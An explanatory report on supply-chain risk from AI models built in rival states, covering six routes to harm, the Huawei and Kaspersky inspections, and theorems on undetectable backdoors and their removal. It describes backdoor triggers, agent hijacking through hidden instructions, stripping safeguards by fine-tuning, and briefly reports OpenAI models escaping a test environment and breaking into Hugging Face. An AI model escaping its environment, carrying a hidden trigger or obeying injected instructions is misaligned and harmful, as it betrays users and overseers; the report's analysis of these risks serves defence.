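# Trust in AI Models Built by Rival States: Provenance, Supply-Chain Risk and Adversarial Evaluation

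## What foreign AI models are and how they could cause harm

Governments and companies have to decide whether to use AI models from developers based in countries regarded as rivals. Most of the current dispute is about the use of Chinese models in the United States and allied countries, chiefly those of DeepSeek, Alibaba (the Qwen family), Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Zhipu, also known as Z.ai (GLM).

Suppose an American insurer wants to use one of these models to summarise claims. It can send each claim to the Chinese developer's servers, or download the model and run it on its own machines. It can also buy claims software from an American company that has built the model into its product, perhaps after training it further. The summaries may be much the same, but the choice affects who can see the claims and who could have tampered with the system.

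An AI model consists mostly of weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it turns input into output. Large models have hundreds of billions of weights or more, and nobody can read them the way a programmer reads code. A model is called open-weight if its developer lets anyone download, run and alter the weights, but the training data usually stays private. In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) reserved the term "open source" for releases that include the data and training code, and classed Meta's Llama as weights-only, along with Qwen and DeepSeek. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which came with the full data recipe. Users of both American and Chinese open-weight models therefore usually get the weights without any way to check what went into them.

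An insurer that sends its claims to the developer's servers is using a hosted service. If it runs the downloaded weights on machines it controls, or on those of a cloud company it has chosen, that is local deployment. The difference mattered to Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing models, in July 2026, when OpenAI models that had escaped from a test environment broke into its systems. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that the company first tried to investigate with leading closed models, but their safety guardrails interfered because the work required sending them real attack commands. The company then used Zhipu's GLM 5.2 on its own hardware to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events, so it could guarantee that no sensitive data went elsewhere.

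The American claims software contains a derivative model if its maker trained the Chinese weights further or otherwise altered them. Such models are common. In *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 reported Hugging Face's summer figures for American open models with more than 100 billion parameters (individual weights). Most of those that appeared between January and July 2026 were Chinese models that someone had fine-tuned, compressed, converted to another format or adapted to a particular chip. Fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of examples, changes what a model does, while converting the format mostly changes how a machine stores it.

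A buyer needs a model's provenance to know what happened to it. Provenance is the record of who made the model, what base model and data they used, and who has changed it since. That record is easy to lose. In November 2026, the chairmen of the US House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party wrote that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and put it into other products without disclosing where it came from.

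### Six routes to harm

Supply-chain risk is the risk that a supplier, or someone acting through it, harms the buyer by way of the product. An AI model can cause such harm by six main routes, which differ in who has to act before harm occurs and what evidence would expose it.

| Route | Who must act | What would reveal it | After local deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection by the host | The provider, or a government that can compel it | Contract terms, the provider's legal duties, server records, leaks | Closed |
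| Malicious code in the files around the weights | Whoever uploaded or altered the files | Scanning the files; running them on an isolated machine | Open |
| Backdoor in the weights | The developer, or anyone who altered the weights later | Finding the trigger and what it sets off; documents from training | Open |
| Slant | The developer, or nobody if it comes from the data | The same questions put to several models, in several languages | Mostly open |
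| Unintended vulnerability | An outside attacker | Trial attacks on several models under the same conditions | Open |
| Loss of access or support | The developer, its government or the buyer's government | Licences, export rules, procurement orders | Partly closed |

Data collection is the simplest of these harms to carry out. The provider's servers need the plain text of a prompt to answer it, so encrypting the connection protects the prompt from eavesdroppers but not from the provider. The customer cannot see what happens to the text afterwards, so the evidence consists largely of contracts, laws and leaks. Running the weights locally ends the problem. If the insurer buys the American product instead, the claims go to the American vendor, and the insurer has to ask whether that vendor runs the weights itself or passes the prompts on to China.

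Malicious code can undo much of this advantage. A downloaded model is a folder containing the weights, settings, a vocabulary file and sometimes scripts that load the model. Files in some older formats, the best known being Python's "pickle", can run commands as soon as somebody opens them. An attacker who got such a file onto the insurer's machines could copy the claims out of them. Ordinary defences against malware work here, though. Newer formats such as "safetensors" hold only numbers, scanners can check the scripts, and a script on a machine without internet access can't send out the data it steals.

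A backdoor is behaviour that someone has deliberately hidden in a model and that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The trigger can be a word, a phrase or a circumstance. For example, a coding model might write sound code for everyone except users whose files mention a certain defence contractor. A malware scanner cannot find the backdoor, because the behaviour is stored in the same numbers as everything else the model has learned. Weights only turn text into more text. They cannot open a network connection or delete a file by themselves, so damage occurs when a person or a program acts on their output. A coding agent with access to passwords could therefore do much more damage than the insurer's summariser, which could do little worse than write misleading summaries.

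A backdoor may come from someone other than the original developer, so finding one in a copy of Qwen would not show that Alibaba had put it there. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that open-weight models often pass through many stages of modification and redistribution, often in several countries, which makes it easier for a single participant to add a backdoor. Hugging Face (2026) found that the share of downloads going to models from independent or unaffiliated developers, many of whom compress and re-upload other people's work, rose from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025.

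Slant is a consistent tilt in a model's answers towards the position of a government or group, and it includes refusing to discuss a topic. In 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the US standards agency NIST that tests AI models, measured slant in DeepSeek's models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that these models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American comparison models did. Slant matters more to a school or a newsroom than to an insurer. A host can also add a filter outside the model. Someone who downloads the model and runs it locally avoids that filter but still gets any slant in the weights.

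The same evaluation illustrates vulnerability, a weakness that others can exploit whether or not anyone intended it. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads while acting on a user's behalf, such as an email or a web page. In a simulated environment, agents running on the most secure DeepSeek model in the evaluation were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents running on leading American models. Running the model locally does little to prevent this, because the insurer's agent would read the attacker's email wherever the weights were stored.

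The provider of a hosted model can cut off its users in an afternoon. Nobody can recall downloaded weights, as Casper and colleagues noted, so a local copy keeps running after the developer withdraws the model, but it gets no fixes and gradually becomes outdated. The next version may also have different licence terms. Lambert listed GLM-5.2 under the permissive MIT licence, but GLM-5.3, released two months later, has a licence that requires a security review above a $10 billion threshold. Moonshot's Kimi K3 requires a separate agreement from companies that sell access to it and pass a $20 million threshold, and Meta attached the same condition to one of its open models.

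Governments can also restrict the supply of models. In October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed that developers get approval before sharing frontier models abroad. In *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, Brand and Lambert (2026) thought the alarm over this proposal was overblown because the draft would automatically approve open-source technology, though they reported others' worry that Beijing could use the framework later. The buyer's own government can cut off supply too. That same month, the US Department of Homeland Security issued an order on DeepSeek that did so for federal civilian procurement.

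### Intended harm, and harm to people who never used the model

Backdoors and malicious scripts are always deliberate. A model can be vulnerable without any ill will from its developer, because a laboratory that spends little on security training will release a model that is easy to hijack, whatever its government wants. Slant can be deliberate or unintended, since a developer may train a model to follow an official line or may train it on text that already does.

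Tests record how a model behaves, which seldom reveals its developer's motive. A hostile developer might even prefer an ordinary weakness to a backdoor, because it could deny that the weakness was deliberate. Motive hardly matters to an insurer deciding whether to let an agent read the company's email, since a model that is easy to hijack is a bad choice either way. But it does affect how much the insurer should worry about faults that its tests did not find.

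The harms described so far fall on the model's user, but people also use models to harm others. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks. Relying on public reports, the House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee wrote that the attacker had used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The attack, as they describe it, did not require the banks to use Chinese AI themselves. The committees also wrote that removing the safeguards from Zhipu's newest model would cost a few thousand dollars in computing.

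An American company that declines to use a Chinese model does not prevent third parties from misusing it, because attackers download their own copies. This risk also has little to do with the developer's nationality. OpenAI could not withdraw its own open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, and Casper and colleagues reported that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Third-party misuse bears on whether anyone should publish powerful weights. Politicians often raise it when debating whether to buy from China, but it is much less relevant to that decision.

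### Ordinary tests and adversarial artefacts

An ordinary quality test measures how well a product does its job under the conditions it will probably meet. If the insurer runs 3,000 randomly chosen claims through the model and finds no bad summaries, it can be about 95% confident that fewer than one claim in 1,000 will produce a bad summary, so long as future claims resemble the sample. This reasoning assumes that where faults occur does not depend on where the tester looks.

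An adversarial artefact is a product that someone examines on the assumption that its maker may have hidden something harmful in it. A maker who plants a backdoor also chooses its trigger, and has good reason to choose one that testers are unlikely to type, so a model that passes 3,000 tests could still be sabotaged. Examiners therefore have to search for the worst input instead of sampling typical ones, inspect the files and weights, and ask who had the chance to change them. Inspectors took this approach to Huawei's network equipment long before anyone applied it to language models. Using it does not imply that the maker has hidden anything, and a Chinese ministry could examine an American model in the same way.

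Only some of the six routes to harm call for the adversarial assumption. Slant and vulnerability show up in ordinary comparisons between models, provided that somebody makes them. Even adversarial testing of a model cannot show what a host does with prompts or whether a licence will change next year. The assumption matters most for backdoors and malicious code, and backdoors are much harder to rule out.

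### How far Chinese models have spread

The question became pressing because people outside China adopted these models very quickly. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, says that most Chinese laboratories publish their models' weights and charge far less than foreign competitors. The Chinese technology news desk 凤凰网科技 reported Hugging Face figures from the end of November showing that leading open models matched the scores of the best closed models on some benchmarks two to five months later (*Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月*, 2026). GLM-5.2 had a list price of $4.40 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text), compared with $50 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

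Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, tracked about 1,500 open language models. By March 2026, the Chinese models had been downloaded 1.15 billion times, 56% of the total, and the American ones 723 million times. Hugging Face reported a lower Chinese share, 41% for the year to March 2026, probably because it counted many kinds of model that Lambert and Brand left out. By February 2026, 70% of new derivative models were built on Chinese ones.

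Qwen accounts for most of this. *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), from China's trade promotion council, CCPIT, gives about 2.045 billion downloads from Hugging Face in 2026 up to August, compared with 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's. Alibaba reports more than 3 billion, but Fortune (2026) took that figure to cover six months and CCPIT took it for a running total across all platforms, so the Hugging Face count is safer to use. Counts of Qwen derivatives also vary, from 170,000 in Hugging Face's autumn figures to the 300,000 that Alibaba claims.

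Download counts are a poor measure of use. Automated software inflates them by fetching the same small model repeatedly, while a company that downloads a model once and copies it to a thousand servers adds only one download to the count. According to 华尔街见闻's account of the summer figures, models with fewer than a billion parameters made up 83% of all downloads where the size was known, and those with more than 100 billion made up 1%. The billions of downloads are therefore largely of models much too small for the agents that worry security officials.

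Traffic figures are a closer measure of real work. OpenRouter, a service that passes prompts on to many different models, handled 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November 2026. According to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*, the top nine models included six Chinese ones, which handled 111 trillion of these tokens (53%), and three American ones, which handled 19 trillion. But OpenRouter's figures exclude use on companies' own servers, the big cloud platforms and the developers' own apps, and its customers may well care more about price than most. Lambert (2026), in *How big is the open model economy today?*, called all the available measurements "incredibly imprecise". After seven months of inquiries, the House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee concluded that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American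 economy and that much of that use was hard to track.

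## What inspections of Huawei and Kaspersky products found

Before AI models, Western governments had to make similar decisions about other products from rival states. Britain let its phone companies buy equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms manufacturer, but had specialists take it apart. The United States removed antivirus software made by Kaspersky, a Russian company, from federal computers, mainly out of concern about who might be able to take control of the software.

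### How Britain inspected Huawei's equipment

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010 under an agreement between Huawei and the British government. Huawei owned the centre and agreed its budget, but its staff of about 40 had to pass Developed Vetting, the clearance required of members of Britain's intelligence services. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, approved the list of products they examined. From 2014 an Oversight Board, with the head of the NCSC as chair and a Huawei executive as deputy, reported every year to the National Security Adviser. Auditors from Ernst & Young checked whether Huawei's headquarters was interfering.

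The staff could read Huawei's source code and tested its equipment in replicas of British networks. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019*, Huawei's headquarters approved the centre's new building for storing all its source code. The centre completed 39 product evaluations in 2018 and 42 in 2019. It normally reported flaws to the NCSC, the affected phone companies and Huawei at the same time. It could delay giving Huawei the details of a nationally important flaw, and did so in 2019.

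The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2018* gave the National Security Adviser only "limited assurance" that Britain had dealt with the risks from Huawei's equipment. HCSEC could not confirm that the code it had reviewed was the code running in British networks, and Huawei's products relied on another company's software that would soon go out of support. The board again gave only limited assurance in 2019 and 2020.

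In 2018 the centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems to the phone companies. It also compared two versions of the software for a 4G base station, the newer of which was supposed to include Huawei's improvements. The older version contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in four different releases. The newer one had only six, but it still appeared to contain code with ten publicly known OpenSSL flaws, some dating to 2006. Huawei's own rules told programmers to use safe versions of the functions that copy data in memory. In several places someone had redefined the safe function's name so that it called the unsafe one, which made the code look compliant. The Oversight Board thought some developers might be actively hiding bad practice.

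### Matching the code to the equipment

Reading source code is useful only if the equipment's software was built from it. A base station runs a binary, a file of machine instructions that a compiler produces from source code. A dishonest manufacturer could show inspectors clean source code and ship a binary made from something else. To check for this, the inspectors compiled the source themselves and compared the result with the manufacturer's binary. A match, apart from differences the inspectors can explain, is called "binary equivalence".

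HCSEC first tried this in 2011 and failed. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* attributes the failure to a team at Huawei's headquarters, which had been sending only the code for features that British phone companies had bought. Huawei promised the full code in December 2016 and appears to have supplied it since 2017. The centre had therefore inspected incomplete code for about six years.

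Having the full source code was not enough to confirm that Huawei's products were built from it, because Huawei's process did not reliably turn the same source into the same binary. Its build machines held leftover source code and other files from earlier builds, and some of its compilers could produce different output from identical input. In a trial of four products, Huawei and the centre could rebuild one by mid-2018, a piece of broadband equipment, but no British company could install that version because it depended on other software versions that their networks did not have. By the end of 2019, eight years after its first attempt, the centre had verified eight product builds with Huawei's cooperation. Even a perfect match would have shown only that the inspectors had read the right code, and would not have made that code safer.

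### Poor engineering or sabotage?

In its 2019 and 2020 reports, the HCSEC Oversight Board said that the NCSC attributed the defects to weak engineering competence and poor security habits, and did not believe they were "a result of Chinese state interference". The board added in 2020 that, to the best of the NCSC's knowledge, nobody had exploited that year's vulnerabilities in Britain. In its *Annual Report 2021*, the board credited Huawei with fixing every vulnerability that the centre reported in 2020, but found no overall improvement in software quality.

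This judgement covered only the defects that the centre had found, so it could not rule out a backdoor that the inspectors had missed. A programmer could also disguise a deliberate weakness as one of the hundreds of ordinary mistakes. Still, a decade of unusually deep access produced plenty of evidence of bad software but no public evidence of sabotage. The flaws were enough to worry the NCSC, because anyone who discovered one and could reach the equipment might use it, including the Chinese state.

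The UK government decided to remove Huawei from 5G networks after the United States tightened sanctions on the company. It did not cite a discovered backdoor. In January 2020, according to the government's *Factsheet 5*, it had chosen to keep "high risk" suppliers out of the most critical parts of the network and cap their share of the rest at 35%. The NCSC then thought Britain could manage the risk from Huawei's access equipment, which connects customers to the network. In May, the tightened sanctions cut Huawei off from chips made with American technology, so it would have to rebuild its supply chain around parts that the NCSC did not trust.

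In July the government banned the purchase of new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of 2020 and ordered the removal of all Huawei equipment from 5G networks by the end of 2027. The UK government's *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027* (2020) explains that the US sanctions made it impossible to keep guaranteeing the security of Huawei's products. The Oversight Board had no input into the decision. By their own account, ministers therefore acted on a forecast about equipment that the centre had not yet examined. The UK government's *Final Huawei Designated Vendor Direction*, the legal order later sent to phone companies, uses the same reasoning to ban any Huawei equipment whose manufacture or supply chain changed because of the US rules, except in fixed fibre access networks.

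### Why the United States removed Kaspersky

Antivirus software would be very useful to a spy because it has to read the files on a computer, has more privileges than most other programs, and receives frequent updates from its maker. In September 2017 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered most federal agencies to start removing Kaspersky products within 90 days.

*Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (Tatel, 2018), the appeal court's opinion, lists the reasons a DHS official gave to Congress: some Kaspersky officials had ties to Russian intelligence, Russian law allowed the intelligence agencies to demand the company's help and to intercept data crossing Russian networks, and antivirus software had broad access to the computers it ran on. Another witness testified that Russia could use the company to reach federal computers even without its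 willing cooperation. In December 2017 Congress enacted a wider ban, which covered the whole federal government and anything Kaspersky had developed "in whole or in part".

None of these reasons was an accusation that Kaspersky had sabotaged its customers, but the press went further. In October 2017 the Wall Street Journal reported that Russian hackers had obtained secret National Security Agency files from a contractor's home computer after Kaspersky's software identified the files. Kaspersky said that its software had picked up an archive containing American hacking tools during an ordinary malware scan, and that the company had deleted the archive and shared it with nobody. In its complaint against the ban, Kaspersky Lab (2018) cited testimony by DHS officials that there was no conclusive evidence the company had ever facilitated a breach of government systems. The government may have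 had classified evidence, but in public it showed only that Russia had the means and a motive to use Kaspersky, not that Russia had done so.

Kaspersky sued over both the directive and the law. A district judge dismissed both cases in May 2018, as the law firm Venable (2018) summarised, and the appeal court upheld the dismissals in November.

Neither court had to decide whether Kaspersky had done anything wrong. The company argued that the law was a bill of attainder, a legislative act that punishes a particular party without a trial, which the US Constitution forbids. The appeal court therefore had to decide whether Congress was punishing Kaspersky or protecting federal computers. A reasonable fear of serious harm was enough to show protection. Tatel wrote that Congress need not wait for threats to "cause empirically provable consequences", and he weighed the chance of an intrusion together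 with the damage it could do. The court used the hearings only as evidence of what Congress had been told, without deciding whether the testimony was true.

The case against the directive failed instead because cancelling it would not have helped Kaspersky, since the law already banned everything the directive banned. The appeal court therefore never examined the evidence behind the directive. Its ruling does not show that Kaspersky was a Russian spying tool, but the lack of public proof does not make the ban legally defective either.

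The appeal court also stressed that the government was only deciding what to use itself. Other customers could still buy Kaspersky's products. In June 2024, however, the US Commerce Department barred the company from selling antivirus and other security software to anyone in the United States. New sales had to stop on 20 July and updates on 29 September. The department's reasons resembled those of 2017: Russia's power over the company, the software's access to customers' data, and Kaspersky's ability to install malicious code or withhold updates. Kaspersky, which had offered to let an outside party verify its products, called these concerns theoretical. The 2018 ruling offers only limited support for the 2024 ban because it concerned a government choosing its own supplier. Partly because of the Kaspersky case, Congress had also passed the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018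 (FASCSA), which created a general procedure for excluding suppliers from federal purchases.

### What late removal cost

Removing Huawei's equipment was expensive because phone companies had already built their networks around it. Johnston (2020), in *UK 5G network faces three-year delay and £2bn extra cost*, reported that the British decision would cost up to £2 billion and delay the 5G network by up to three years. Even the smaller job of updating or replacing the circuit boards that ran the outdated third-party software was slow, because it often meant sending someone to the site. Huawei and the phone companies had dealt with 17% of the boards by the end of 2019. They fixed another 35% in 2020, while 23% reached the end of their supported life, leaving a quarter still to do.

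In the United States, many small rural phone companies had bought equipment from Huawei and from ZTE, another Chinese manufacturer, because it was cheap. A March 2020 law created a programme to reimburse them for replacing it. Congress set aside $1.9 billion, but the approved claims came to $4.98 billion, so the Federal Communications Commission, which runs the programme, could pay only about 40% of each claim at first. Some companies could not afford to finish the work. Congress authorised the missing $3.08 billion in December 2024.

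### What carries over to model weights

Model weights are harder to inspect than Huawei's software because they have no readable source code. The nearest equivalent is the training data and code, but even an inspector who had both could not tell exactly what the finished model would do by reading them.

Rebuilding a model to check it is not practical either. An inspector would have to repeat the training, which can cost millions of dollars for a large model. The result would probably still differ from the original, because chips working in parallel may add numbers in a different order each time, and the rounding differences build up over a long training run. HCSEC had readable code and a manufacturer willing to help, both of which someone inspecting Qwen usually lacks, and it still needed eight years to match eight builds.

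Access to a model's weights makes it much easier to confirm that the tested product is the one in use. A tester can calculate a hash, a short string of characters that identifies a file, and the user can check that their own copy has the same one. For an unaltered local copy, this solves a problem that occupied HCSEC for years. It does not work for a hosted service, because the provider can change the model without the customer seeing the file. A derivative model also has a different hash and needs its own tests. HCSEC had a similar problem in 2019, when it had to analyse five versions of one 5G base station for four phone companies.

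Kaspersky's software depended on a continuing connection to its maker, but downloaded weights do not. A law that lets Beijing give orders to the developer matters less once the weights are on the user's machines, although it could have affected what the developer put into them before release. The program that runs the weights still needs security updates, but another supplier can provide them. A hosted Chinese model is much closer to the Kaspersky case.

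The insurer's summariser also needs less access than antivirus software, since it needs access only to the claims. An agent with the company's passwords has access closer to that of antivirus software, even when it runs locally.

The NCSC would not assume that its findings about existing Huawei equipment held for equipment it had not examined, and it warned in 2019 that a single good build would give no confidence in a product's long-term security. The same caution applies to AI models, both hosted and local. GLM-5.3 has different weights from GLM-5.2, so good test results for GLM-5.2 are weak evidence about hidden behaviour in GLM-5.3.

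Replacing a model should usually be cheaper than replacing a phone network because no one has to replace physical equipment. A company that knows where it uses the model can install another one, repeat any fine-tuning and test the result. Finding every copy may be harder. The ban on Kaspersky covered other companies' products that contained its software, so agencies had to know what was inside the products they had bought. A business that bought a renamed derivative of a Chinese model might not know it had anything to remove.

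## What testing can prove about a model in theory

Even if HCSEC had matched every Huawei product to its source code, the compiler used to build the software could still have inserted a backdoor. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, described this kind of attack in his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*.

Thompson changed a compiler so that it recognised the source code of Unix's login program and made the compiled program accept a secret password. Anyone reading the compiler's source code would have noticed the change, so he also made the compiler recognise its own source code and add both tricks whenever it compiled itself. After compiling this version once, he could delete the tricks from the source. Clean source code then produced a compromised compiler, which produced a compromised login program. Thompson concluded that "no amount of source-level verification or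 scrutiny" protects people from untrusted code. According to the online notes *Trusting Trust*, he later confirmed that he had carried out the attack internally. Somebody discovered it only because a bug made the compiler one byte longer each time it compiled itself.

Inspectors who rebuilt a product with such a compiler would get an exact match, including the backdoor. David A. Wheeler later worked out a defence in his doctoral dissertation. Inspectors compile the suspect compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler, use the result to compile the same source code again, and compare the output with the suspect file. This works because compiling can be made exactly repeatable. Large models usually can't be retrained with exactly the same result, so someone who had read all of Qwen's training data and code and found them harmless would still have to trust whoever ran the training.

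### How much a clean run of tests proves

Examiners who cannot clear a model by reading its source can still test it. Suppose a backdoor's trigger appears in a fraction p of all prompts, and a tester draws n prompts at random. Each prompt lacks the trigger with probability 1 − p, so the chance that at least one contains it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If the trigger appears in one prompt per million, 10,000 random prompts have only about a 1% chance of including it. A 95% chance requires about 3 million prompts. The tester must also recognise the bad output, which is hard if the backdoor produces a plausible but wrong summary.

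By the same formula, a model that fails at rate p will pass n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so a tester who sees no failures in n tests can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n. That is why the insurer's 3,000 good summaries gave a limit of one bad summary in 1,000. With 10,000 clean tests the limit falls to 3 in 10,000, but a service that handles a million requests a day could still fail about 300 times a day. Lowering the limit to one failure a day would take 3 million clean tests.

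These limits depend on later prompts resembling the tested ones, and an attacker can send prompts that don't. Suppose the insurer's model approves any claim containing a certain 12-character code. No honest customer types the code, so the tests find nothing, and the insurer correctly concludes that the model handles ordinary claims well. The attacker then submits a claim with the code. Running the model on 3 million old claims instead of 3,000 would not have helped, because none of them contains the code either. A trigger can even be something that does not exist at the time of the test, such as the name of a future product.

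Testers can do better by guessing what an attacker would choose. If the trigger is the name of a defence contractor, a hundred prompts that mention the contractor may be enough to expose it. Guessing does not work against an arbitrary code, because there are too many possibilities. There are about 4.7 × 10¹⁸ codes of 12 letters and digits, and trying them all at a million a second would take about 150,000 years. Testers would need some way to work out such a trigger from the model's behaviour or weights.

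### Backdoors that no efficient examiner can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that in some cases no practical method can detect a backdoor in a model. Their example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company could secretly sell applicants a way to get approved by changing the last few digits of the amount they ask for.

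"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" defines a backdoor as undetectable if no efficient examiner can tell the model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. An examiner is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the problem size n, such as n² or n³. A black-box examiner can only send the model inputs and see its answers, while a white-box examiner also has the weights and a full description of the model.

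Their black-box result covers any classifier, meaning any model that sorts inputs into categories. It uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. The dishonest company builds a signature checker into the model. For every loan application, the checker treats part of the data as a message and the rest as a possible signature. Ordinary applications fail the check, and the model handles them normally. If an application contains a valid signature, the model gives whatever answer the company wants.

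To set off this backdoor, a tester would have to forge a signature. At the usual security level, that should take around 2¹²⁸ operations, or about 3 followed by 38 zeros. Seeing other people's triggered applications does not help anyone make a new one. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography needs the same assumption. However, Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the checker from a white-box examiner, who can read the weights and might see it without being able to trigger the backdoor.

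The white-box result is much stronger but covers far fewer models. It applies to small networks with one hidden layer between input and output, in particular those trained with random Fourier features. This method fills the hidden layer with random numbers and trains only the output layer. The company can run exactly the training program the bank asked for, on the bank's own data, and cheat only by picking numbers that look random but follow a faint pattern along a secret direction. Moving an input slightly in that direction reverses the model's answer.

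An examiner who could spot the pattern could also find short vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Cryptographers believe this is hard even for quantum computers. For a different type of one-hidden-layer network, the proof relies instead on the difficulty of the "planted clique" problem, which is to find a small group of points, all connected to each other, hidden in a large random graph. Both white-box backdoors are easy to copy, because anybody who compares a triggered input with the original learns the secret direction.

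Goldwasser and colleagues described the white-box result as a proof of concept. A large language model has many layers, and training changes all of them, so a pattern in the initial random numbers might not survive. They left that question open, so the theorem does not show that someone could hide a backdoor in Qwen from an examiner who has its weights.

Further training by the buyer may not remove a backdoor. "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that a developer can rewrite any neural network so that gradient descent, the standard training method, leaves its weights, and any backdoor in them, unchanged. But a buyer who tried to fine-tune such a model would soon notice that it was not learning.

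### Whether the cryptography still holds

These proofs hold only if their cryptographic assumptions do, and in 2026 AI systems found weaknesses in several kinds of cryptography. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that in July the company's researchers used an AI model to significantly weaken HAWK, a signature scheme. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but did not name the affected systems. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed and advised people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the most common older methods.

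If a developer had built a backdoor with RSA signatures, someone who knew of such a weakness might now be able to forge the trigger. But the black-box theorem does not depend on RSA, HAWK or any other particular scheme, so a developer can choose any secure one. Anthropic and OpenAI reported that their findings do not affect NIST's newer "post-quantum" standards.

The white-box theorem is more exposed because it depends on lattices. In November, Anthropic released a quantum algorithm for certain lattice problems. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the algorithm works on structured lattices, whose extra algebraic regularity makes encryption faster, and that it gives an advantage only at sizes far larger than anyone uses. The backdoor proof relies on general lattices, without that structure. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s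 Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, reports that Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices and that some of its other results strengthened the case for relying on them.

In August, Daniel Simon announced a quantum algorithm that would solve lattice problems in polynomial time. This would have been more serious if the algorithm had worked. According to an update to *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026), three other researchers then proved that it could not work, even with repairs.

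Researchers have also found "subexponential" attacks, which are faster than exponential ones but can still be slower than any polynomial. Some that CIRG mentioned target structured lattices and use OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long a standard logic problem takes to solve. *Provably Subexponential Algorithms for Bounded-Error LWE with Few Samples* (2026) concerns a close relative of the problem behind the white-box backdoor. Such results might force an attacker to use larger keys, but the theorems fail only if someone finds a polynomial-time attack on their assumptions, and none of these findings provides one.

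### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) argued in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a user can sometimes remove a backdoor that nobody can detect, just as people wash their hands without first checking for germs.

They started from an older method that corrects a faulty program without finding out which inputs it gets wrong. Suppose a program for adding numbers gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, and then asks it to add the two results, so that u cancels out. Each of the three steps has a 15% chance of being wrong, so the final answer is wrong at most 45% of the time. If the user repeats this with many values of u and takes the most common answer, the chance of an error becomes tiny.

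A similar trick works for a model that predicts a number, such as the cost of a claim. The user asks the model about randomly chosen points on a straight line through the suspicious claim, rather than about the claim itself, and works out the answer from the results. A backdoor that affects only a few rare inputs will rarely affect the random points, and repeating the process and taking the median removes the occasional bad answer. The method needs only black-box access and works however well the backdoor is hidden.

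The method's guarantee holds only if the model is accurate on average and the correct answers follow a fairly simple mathematical rule. The proofs cover answers close to a linear or polynomial formula, and a class of yes-or-no rules that includes small decision trees. The user can check the model's average accuracy by random testing, but has to assume from knowledge of the task that the correct answers follow such a rule.

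In the basic version for linear formulas, a model with 1,000 input numbers must also usually be about 20,000 times more precise than the corrected answer needs to be, although a refined version requires less precision. An insurer might be able to use the method on a simple pricing model. But nobody has a formula for the correct summary of a claim, so the proofs do not apply to the insurer's summariser. Goldwasser and colleagues called their results preliminary evidence that such methods could work on real models.

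### How far the theorems apply to real models

The theorems prove that a developer could plant certain backdoors, but they are not evidence that any developer has. They apply equally to American and Chinese models. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues wrote that anyone using a classifier from an untrusted party must assume the risk of a backdoor. That is reasonable if it means that tests cannot eliminate the risk, but the theorems do not measure how large the risk is. A buyer has to estimate that from other evidence, including the developer's motives and record.

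Detection may still be possible in practice despite these theorems, because an attacker may use a method that is easier to expose. In published research, the usual way to plant a backdoor in a language model is to add "poisoned" examples to its training data. Some contain the trigger and the bad response, while others show normal behaviour. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that backdoors planted only in this way cannot have the protection of a digital signature. The model has to learn from the examples how to recognise the trigger, and an examiner with equally many examples, correctly marked as containing the trigger or not, can learn the same rule by running the same training.

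Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters matched the proof. The attacker and the examiner both succeeded when the secret rule was learnable, but neither did better than chance when learning it was as hard as solving a cryptographic problem.

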